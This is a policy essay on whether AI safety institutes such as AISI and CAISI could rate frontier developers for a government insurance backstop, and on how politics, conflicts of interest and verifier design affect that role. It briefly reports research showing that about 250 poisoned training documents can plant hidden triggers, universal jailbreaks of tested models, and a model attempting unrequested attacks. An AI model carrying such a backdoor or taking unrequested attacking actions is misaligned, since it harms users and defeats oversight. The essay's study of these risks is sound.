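AISI also does research with developers. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a language model, even in the largest model they tested. Joint research can therefore produce findings that are awkward for the whole industry. But this study did not show that one company's product was worse than another's, as a rating would.

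Developers also give money to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that AISI launched in 2025. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among its backers, and OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million to it in February 2026. The fund doesn't pay AISI's testers, and OpenAI's grant is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Even so, an assessor would do better not to run a fund that insured companies pay into.

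Free use of the models probably saves AISI little money. The earlier calculation put 42 attempts on AISI's simulated network at up to 4.2 billion tokens, which would cost up to $42,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. AISI could easily afford that. It depends on developers mainly for permission to test, because it cannot buy access to unreleased models.

### When a finding raises the premium

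Suppose a developer discovers that a simple attack gets past its biological safeguards. Today it can tell AISI and get help. Under a backstop, telling AISI might trigger the $10 million surcharge from the earlier example, so the developer has a reason to stay quiet.

A fine for concealment could restore the incentive to tell. Let *S* be the surcharge, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the assessor finds the flaw unaided. Telling costs the developer *S*. Silence costs *p* × (*S* + *F*) on average. Leaving aside the value of AISI's help, telling is cheaper only if

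*F* > *S* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

| Chance that the assessor finds the flaw unaided | Fine needed to make telling cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $90 million |
| 30% | More than $23 million |
| 50% | More than $10 million |
| 80% | More than $2.5 million |

An assessor that tests well can therefore rely on modest fines, but a weak one needs fines so large that a government might hesitate to impose them. The weak assessor would also have to prove that the developer knew about the flaw.

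The scheme could instead waive the surcharge for any flaw that a developer reports promptly and repairs by a deadline. The developer would then pay only for the repair. But neither a waiver nor a fine would do much to preserve informal conversation. An engineer who now mentions a vague worry to an AISI tester would probably have to clear it with a lawyer first, and such worries often lead to useful tests.

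The testers' incentives would change as well. They can be lenient without falsifying anything, by stopping a search early or using a weaker scaffold. If cover requires safeguards to withstand five hours of expert attack, a team that stops after four will miss any attack that would have succeeded in the fifth. An institute afraid of losing access to the next model has a reason to be lenient each time, and outsiders could not tell from the result.

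AISI's record so far suggests otherwise. It reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, and it published the 2026 runs in which models attacked real targets. It lost access in September 2026 after a White House request, so the loss is not evidence that developers punish harsh findings. But AISI produced these results as a research body, and they did not raise any developer's insurance bill, so nobody knows how AISI or the developers would behave if findings did.

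### Advising on a safeguard and then grading it

Private insurers are comfortable combining advice with assessment. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, built its business on engineers who inspected customers' boilers and told them what to repair. Nuclear insurers still adjust premiums based on their engineers' safety reports. The same engineer may well recommend a new valve one year and inspect it the next.

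This works because the insurer loses money if its engineer grades a customer too generously. An AISI official would lose nothing if a generous grade led to a claim, because taxpayers would pay it. A private insurer can also risk offending one customer among thousands, whereas the institutes deal with about five important developers.

An institute would find it awkward to grade its own advice, even if its staff were honest. If AISI recommends a filter that later fails, it can't give a bad grade without admitting that its advice was poor, and the developer would point this out in an appeal.

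There is also a technical problem. A developer that repairs everything AISI finds will tend to do well on AISI's next test, because the repairs are fitted to AISI's methods. Suppose a team finds eight weaknesses, the developer repairs them all, and the same team tests again and finds nothing. The model could still have weaknesses that the team missed both times.

A second team, working separately on the original version, can help to estimate this. Suppose it finds six weaknesses, three of which the first team also found. If every weakness was equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, the estimated total is

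8 × 6 ÷ 3 = 16

The two teams together found 11 of an estimated 16 weaknesses, so about five remain undiscovered. The first team alone would have passed a model that still had about eight. Both teams will tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to find, which increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total too low, so the true number is more likely to be above 16 than below it.

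### Would separate teams or fixed disclosure duties be enough?

Separate teams would deal with most of the self-grading problem. AISI has enough people for this because, by the earlier estimate, assessment would need 20 of its 100 technical staff, leaving plenty to advise developers. CAISI, with roughly 30 people, would struggle to staff both teams.

But the two teams would still share a director and rely on the same developers for access to models. If a developer reacted to a bad grade by withholding its next model from the institute, the advisers would lose access too, and the director would have a reason to pressure the graders.

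American workplace safety regulation has an example of this separation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration funds free advice for small businesses from consultants who work apart from its inspectors. The consultants do not issue fines and normally do not tell the inspectors what they find. In return, the employer must correct serious hazards. If it refuses, the consultants can refer it to the inspectors.

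AISI's advisers could follow the same rule, keeping a flaw out of the rating while the developer repaired it. For a few weeks, though, the government would be insuring a risk that some of its own staff knew about. The advisers would have to tell the graders at once about any flaw that could contribute to mass casualties.

Aviation has gone further by having a separate agency collect candid reports. The FAA started a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names. It has since received about two million, which is fairly strong evidence that people talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them. But removing names would not work for frontier AI, because any useful description of a flaw would identify which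 of five companies had built the model.

Both sides can also choose what to reveal, a weakness that fixed disclosure duties would address. The developer would have to report every known flaw above an agreed severity. The institute would have to give the insurer every test result, including those from abandoned runs, so that the insurer could tell if a search had been stopped early.

These duties would work only if staff had legal protection. Former employees of AI companies told the Commons business committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns. Mint reports that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries about new systems in private. A duty to inform the insurer would have to override both kinds of contract.

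With both measures in place, an institute could probably advise developers and grade them without doing either job much worse. Neither measure would stop a minister or a White House official from pressuring the director.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as head of CAISI in April 2026. According to Transformer, the White House had him removed, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. In the Commerce Department's milder version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department had chosen somebody else while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and induction. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials demanded Burns's resignation after the White House realised where he had worked.

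An assessor could have good reason to worry about a director who used to work for an insured company, and the usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the former employer. By most accounts, the White House objected to Burns because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, not because it feared he would favour the company. A future director could reasonably conclude that giving a generous rating to a developer out of favour with the government would hurt their career.

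Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns and resigned on 20 July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes no disagreement and reports an official's claim that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting head, a Commerce spokesperson said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

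### Reporting to the White House

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run CAISI. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

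The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is unclear whether the request was for a looser version of the October plan or a separate arrangement.

Either version would be a problem for an insurer's assessor. A developer unhappy with its rating would know which White House official to contact. If that official then spoke to the testers informally, an appeal body or auditor might have no document to examine.

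### The halt in publishing

In June, administration officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop issuing model assessments while the government carried out the 2 June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests for frontier models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some officials complained that CAISI was already doing that work. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, urged the administration to preserve the centre's power.

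OpenAI's support may reflect the value it places on competent testers, which it has good reason to want. The company may also prefer a civilian partner with no power over it to a security agency that could delay a launch. Either motive could weaken if CAISI issued a rating that cost the company money.

White House officials had already told CAISI in May to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June with questions about the publishing halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Five months after the halt began, the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing.

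Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps criminals. But CAISI's earlier publications show how politics can influence which results the public sees. In a 30 September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

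The gap is large and may well be real, but it also suited a government that wanted customers to buy American. An insurer would want the same kind of comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials in Washington would be less reliably pleased with the result. If the results stayed classified, government underwriters could still use them, but private insurers and developers could not check that CAISI had applied the same standard to everyone.

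### CAISI's small part in the Mythos and Fable decisions

The government's suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June was the nearest thing yet to an official judgement that a model was too dangerous to leave on the market. CAISI had little to do with it. Amazon researchers raised the alarm after finding something worrying in Fable 5. A reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many cybersecurity experts who saw the researchers' report said other models could do the same and the government had overreacted.

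CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and somebody briefed Fall on its abilities. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the outcome, which it attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) puts much of the blame on personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. A White House official told Axios that the White House had no choice. Fall took part in the talks about restoring access, but the pressure to restore it came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

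In July the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV. A body that the government does not consult about vulnerability reports or the suspension of a model would have trouble getting its risk ratings accepted.

The episode also shows that political pressure can raise a rating as well as lower it. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. If a premium rose for a similar reason, the backstop would charge a developer more for being careful.

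### The case for staying close to power

Some people argue that a closer tie to the president would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and its influence depends on who chooses to. Kratsios, one of the two officials its senior staff may now report to, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

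Britain's experience gives the argument some support. In July 2026 Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister, and in October the Budget gave it another £120 million. 10 Downing Street says that in November he described its warning letter to a parliamentary committee and asked AISI to publish it. AISI might have received the money anyway after a summer of AI hacking incidents. But its views plainly reach the prime minister, while CAISI has little to show so far for its own move towards the White House, with its allocation still at $10 million in November.

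Being close to political leaders helps an institute more when it gives advice than when it issues ratings, because advice is useless if nobody listens, while a rating has to be the same whoever receives it. An institute that did both jobs would need access to the prime minister or president to deliver its warnings, but also protection from their influence over its ratings.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into statute, which would help insulate it from political influence, according to Transformer. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth.

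Congress could also try to protect CAISI's director from dismissal, but that protection might not survive a legal challenge. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A legal duty to publish a summary of each rating by a fixed date would be more secure. An official who wanted a different rating would then have to change it in public or miss the deadline.

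### AISI and Britain's hopes for AI investment

AISI has always had colleagues whose job was to attract the companies it tests. Until July 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave AISI its present name and announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The department also set up zones where data centres get easier planning approval and access to power.

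One of the first big projects was a data-centre campus that OpenAI planned with Nscale, a British company. OpenAI pulled out earlier in 2026, citing regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The withdrawal shows that a large developer can take investment away from ministers who displease it, but it is not evidence that anybody asked AISI to go easy on OpenAI.

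The move to the Cabinet Office left testing and promotion in the same department. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) places AISI alongside a new AI Taskforce meant to unlock opportunities for growth, and Jade Leung now has posts in both. Narayan, the AI minister, divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He is proud of Britain's early access to models, which he called "really, really unique" in an interview quoted in ITPro's *Reports*. A minister in that position would not welcome a rating that made a developer reconsider granting such access.

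AISI has still published results that were inconvenient to companies ministers were courting. In September 2026, months after OpenAI abandoned the data centre, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted far more unrequested attacks than its predecessor. That is better evidence of independence than the November letter, which criticised the state of safety techniques in general and happened to support Burnham's plans for the G20. But no statute protects AISI if a minister objects. Burnham moved it between departments within days of taking office. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned at the time that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

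Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that widening AISI's remit in this way would need a deliberate political decision. The wider remit would also give AISI an interest in the success of companies that might sell their services to the developers it was rating.

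The banking study suggests that examiners' place in government can affect their ratings, even without bribes or promises of a job. State examiners used the same rules as federal ones but gave more weight to the local economy, and their ratings were more lenient. AISI's position is similar enough to be a concern, because it is part of a government that badly wants AI investment, but nobody has done an equivalent study of it.

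### The state insurer's interest in a low rating

A backstop would add a pressure that neither institute has faced, because a low risk rating would please almost everyone for years. Suppose the true chance of a claim on the whole scheme is 1% a year, but the assessor puts it at 0.1%. With the $15 billion average payout used earlier, developers would together pay $15 million a year to cover an expected annual loss of $150 million, saving $135 million.

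If the assessor set the premium too low, the mistake would probably stay hidden for years. At a true chance of 1% a year, there is a 95% probability of no claim in five years, so the minister who approved the premium would most likely have moved on before anybody could prove it wrong. When a claim did come, the taxpayer would get the bill all at once. If the assessor charged too much, developers would complain immediately and might put their next data centre somewhere else.

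A private insurer faces some of the same temptation, since low prices win customers. But its shareholders lose money when claims arrive, and its reinsurers have a reason to check its estimates beforehand. A government backstop is the top layer, so no one above it would lose money by failing to check its estimates.

American flood insurance shows how the pressure works. In 2012 Congress told the federal flood programme to raise many premiums closer to the level the risk justified. Homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed or slowed many of the increases. By 2017 the programme could not repay what it had borrowed to cover past floods, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt. The engineers' maps of flood risk were imperfect, but the decisive step was Congress's choice to hold down many premiums that it knew were too low.

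AI developers have far fewer votes than homeowners, but they have more money and easier access to ministers, so an honest rating from AISI or CAISI would not be enough to prevent ministers from undercharging them. The law could require ministers who charge less than the rating implies to record the difference as a subsidy in that year's budget. This would make a discount visible only if the rating was sound, because a minister who persuaded the assessor to lower its estimate could charge less without recording a subsidy.

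## Ways to divide the assessor's work

A government could relieve some of this pressure by dividing the assessor's work among several bodies. AISI and CAISI could set premiums themselves, supply test results to a separate insurer, oversee private verifiers, or leave most of the assessment to insurers who would lose money if their assessments were wrong. The institutes are best suited to supplying test results, particularly if developers cover the layer of losses below the government's with their own money. All four arrangements depend on access to the models.

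An imaginary application shows the differences. Larch, an American developer, applies in September for a year of cover from 1 January. The government would pay up to $30 billion of Larch's liabilities above $20 billion, as in the earlier examples. Larch qualifies only if its safeguards withstand five hours of expert attack. The premium is $20 million a year, plus a $10 million surcharge if tests show Larch is clearly riskier than other developers. Larch doesn't know that an expert could get past its biological safeguards in three hours. On 1 May it plans to release a new model that is much better at cyberattacks.

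### The institute as underwriter

In September, Larch gives the institute its model, with and without safeguards, and its accounts, security records and figures on customer use. Ten testers work for four weeks and find the three-hour attack. The institute refuses cover until Larch repairs the safeguards. In a second test in November, testers find no way past them in five hours. The institute then sets a $20 million premium with help from actuaries borrowed from another department.

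Larch submits its new model at the start of April. The same testers already know how Larch's safeguards work, so they finish before the launch. They report the improvement in cyber capability, and the institute adds the surcharge for the last eight months of the year, which comes to $6.7 million.

This is probably the fastest arrangement. If an actuary suspects that a reassuring result came from a weak scaffold, a tester in the same office can tell them that day whether it did. This makes underwriters less likely to misread a test.

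The institute still lacks insurance skills of its own, and the people who told Larch what to repair still judge the repair. If Larch appeals against its premium, the institute has to defend its research as well as its price. Taxpayers still pay if the testers miss the weakness.

### The institute as supplier of evidence

Larch could instead apply to a public insurer in the treasury, and the insurer would ask the institute to test the model. The institute would report that an expert got past the safeguards in three hours, and say how many people searched and for how long. The insurer would refuse cover until Larch repaired the safeguards, then set the price using the new test result, Larch's accounts and its records of use. In April the institute would test the new model, and the insurer would need perhaps two more weeks to change the premium.

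The institute could also supply the summary scores from classified tests that Trout and colleagues propose. A private evaluator can check whether a model explains published laboratory methods, but it cannot compare the answers with secret knowledge of how weapons work. A government can make that comparison and tell the underwriter only whether the model raised concern.

To turn a test result into a premium, the underwriter needs to know how often the test is wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, each with an expected loss of $50 million a year, and the other 80 each have an expected loss of $5 million a year. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models. The table shows how the fair premium for a flagged model depends on how many safer models the test also flags.

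| Safer models flagged by mistake | Flagged models that are dangerous | Fair premium for a flagged model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 80 (20%) | 18 of 34 (53%) | $29 million |
| 4 of 80 (5%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | $42 million |

The underwriter sees the same flag in both cases, but the fair premium is about 45% higher in the second. The government could publish estimated error rates without revealing any of the questions. It could base the estimates on older models it has studied thoroughly, although the rates might not hold for newer ones. Larch would also need a way to challenge a score, perhaps before a panel whose members have security clearance.

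In the United States, the scores might not come from CAISI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review each model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. If Larch submitted its model on 1 April, a review that took all 60 days would end in late May, a month after the planned launch. The NSA would then hold the most useful evidence, and CAISI would have less to offer an insurer.

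If the institute runs the tests and the treasury sets the prices, the actuarial work goes to people trained to do it. Ministers could still press the treasury, instead of the institute, to undercharge. But the institute would have recorded its result before the treasury set the price, so an auditor could more easily find an unexplained discount.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under a licensing scheme, Larch hires a private verifier that the government has approved. The verifier finds the three-hour attack, recommends a repair and reports to the insurer. The institute approves the verifier's methods in advance and repeats some of its tests. By the earlier estimate, testing every release from five developers takes about 14 full-time staff. Repeating one test in five would take about three staff, which even CAISI could provide.

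Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this approach uses private specialists' expertise, capacity and incentive to compete. Gottheimer counters that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill depends on that argument, but the point about clearances is hard to dispute for tests that use classified information.

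The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and the job of licensing verifiers. According to CSIS, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build frontier models would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment, and again every six months. The verifier would see unredacted documents, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. But Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their verifiers' recommendations. An insurer could make following them a condition of cover.

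Six months between reviews is long enough for a developer to release and replace a model without any review. If a developer releases a model every four months and the first review coincides with a release, one model in three is replaced before anyone reviews it, and the model on sale is unreviewed for half of the year. CAISI's director could order extra audits, but they would help only if the director learned of the new model.

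The draft's sponsors split it up, and eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on verifiers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Under the revised plan, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers instead of CAISI. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a verifier. Assessment would be continuous, with access to records at any time, so Larch's verifier could examine the new model before its release in May. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary,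 who could suspend the model.

The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill specifies about the office that would implement it. It also points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. If more compute-efficient training methods produced dangerous models below the threshold, the developers of those models would not need a verifier.

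Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and any bill that has not become law by then will have to start again.

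If Congress passed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an insurer would still have to estimate a model's expected catastrophic damage to set a price, even after a verifier's approval. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $40 billion a year to its users could therefore pass with expected catastrophic damage of $1 billion a year, and the insurer would receive none of the benefits.

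### Verification and liability in state and British proposals

Laws passed or proposed in several American states would reward verification with protection in court. Connecticut passed a law in June that allows the state to license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. Courts would have to give a verification defined weight as evidence. CSIS describes two California bills that were still pending in August. One would shield certified systems from some liability, and the other would regulate AI auditors. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked for. Victims could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, deception of the verifier or concealment of a serious risk.

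This protection can lower a premium without making anyone safer. In the earlier example, cutting the share of damage that victims could recover eliminated the government's payout but left victims to bear another $15 billion. A state that wanted a backstop to compensate victims would therefore have to be careful about shielding the developers it insured.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification and inadequate liability as separate gaps. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee wants a regulator that can demand verification, independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use, a duty on developers to prevent harm, and a clear liability regime. Clear liability would help an insurer at least as much as verification would, because an insurer can't price cover without knowing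 when a developer must pay.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the catastrophe-bond proposal, objects to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. CSIS reports that he compares this arrangement to the one credit rating agencies had before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies for ratings and could approach several until they found a cooperative one.

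Shopping around can work even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each has an 80% chance of finding Larch's three-hour attack, and Larch can get preliminary opinions before it hires one. A single verifier has a 20% chance of missing the attack. If three work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five, the most that Connecticut can license, it is 67%.

CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. The state bills would also stop verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. An insurer that relied on a verifier would still have its own money at risk, so it would have reason to check the verifier's work.

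The comparison overstates how unregulated the rating agencies were. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had recognised the leading ones since 1975, and in 2006 Congress gave it power to register and inspect them. That power came too late to affect many of the ratings that failed, and the law barred the commission from regulating the agencies' methods. Licensing assessors therefore helps only if the licensor examines their work.

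The FRONTIER Act is a better answer to Weil on this point. The under secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods and independence before granting a licence. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had not acted on its recommendations. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on verifiers' independence. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anyone discovered its mistakes. Even Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

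The government could deal with Weil's objection more directly by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a levy. Larch could not then choose its verifier, and the chance of missing the attack would stay at 20%. An experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence for this approach. The economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Verifying AI is harder than measuring pollution, but the verifiers' incentives are similar.

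### Insurers with money at stake

Weil would prefer assessors who lose money when they are wrong. Larch would apply to a private insurer, and the government would cover only losses above the insurer's limit. But today's insurers would have too little at stake. If Larch's weakness adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a disaster, an insurer with a $50 million limit would expect to lose an extra $50,000 a year. A 40-week evaluation would cost about $730,000 at AISI's average spending per technical employee, so the insurer would save money by skipping it.

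Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by a few major developers. The law would require these developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. It would forbid pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer's captive would have little independence from it. Trout favours a single specialised insurer. Critics of regulation by insurance have found cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. A single mutual would at least not need to compete on price.

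Suppose Larch and four rivals own a mutual that pays the first $20 billion of any member's liability and collects the money equally from all five afterwards. Each member would owe $4 billion after a disaster that used up the $20 billion, so Larch's weakness costs each an expected $4 million a year, or $20 million in total. That easily justifies a $730,000 test. The mutual's engineers find the three-hour attack in September, and Larch's rivals insist on a repair. The rivals also want the engineers to test the new model before May, because they would share the bill if it caused a disaster.

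The rivals might also want to see Larch's secrets or delay its launch. The mutual would need its own staff, and members should not have access to one another's files. Collecting the money could be difficult too. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold would owe most of three years' revenue after one disaster, so the mutual would need to collect some of it in advance.

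The members also have little reason to care about losses above $20 billion. A precaution that reduced a possible liability from $50 billion to $25 billion would save taxpayers $25 billion and the mutual nothing. The government could correct this by making the mutual pay 10% of losses above $20 billion, so that the same precaution would save its members $2.5 billion. The institutes would still have to supply the classified scores, because the mutual could not produce them.

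An American mutual might ease Britain's access problem, because its American engineers could inspect models that the US government had withheld from AISI. Britain could then reinsure the mutual and accept its assessment, knowing that the members had $20 billion at risk. AISI would have to check the mutual's methods, though, and might still be unable to repeat the tests.

### Comparing the four arrangements

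The table compares the arrangements on the assumption that the law gives the assessor whatever powers each proposal includes.

| Arrangement | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Who pays for a missed weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute underwrites | Needs a legal right to test | Strong in testing, weak in insurance | Exposed to ministers and developers | Fastest | Taxpayers |
| Institute supplies evidence | Needs the same right, but can include classified results | Each body does what it knows | Pressure on prices moves to the treasury | A short delay between test and price | Taxpayers, and any insurer below them |
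| Licensed verifiers | A condition of the developer's legal duties | Broad, but few clearances | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Fast if assessment is continuous | Taxpayers; the verifier may lose its licence |
| Developers' mutual | A condition of cover | Must hire testers and actuaries | Strong up to the mutual's limit | Fast | Members first, then taxpayers |

Licensing would do the most to relieve CAISI's staff shortage, but the risk of leniency would shift to the verifiers and the licensor. The commerce secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, so the White House could pressure the licensor as it has pressured CAISI. A mutual would reduce the temptation to undercharge much more than licensing would, because its members would pay for one another's accidents. But the government would still have to judge the most extreme losses, for which there is the least evidence.

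A combined scheme could use the mutual for the first $20 billion and a treasury insurer above that, with the institute giving both the same test results. Verifiers assigned by the government could inspect security and internal use of models, which AISI does not regularly assess. Larch might then face three sets of inspectors within a few weeks. To avoid delaying each launch, the inspectors would have to share records and agree in advance which of each other's tests they would accept. But if all three relied on the same test, they could all miss the same weakness, so at least one should test the safeguards independently.
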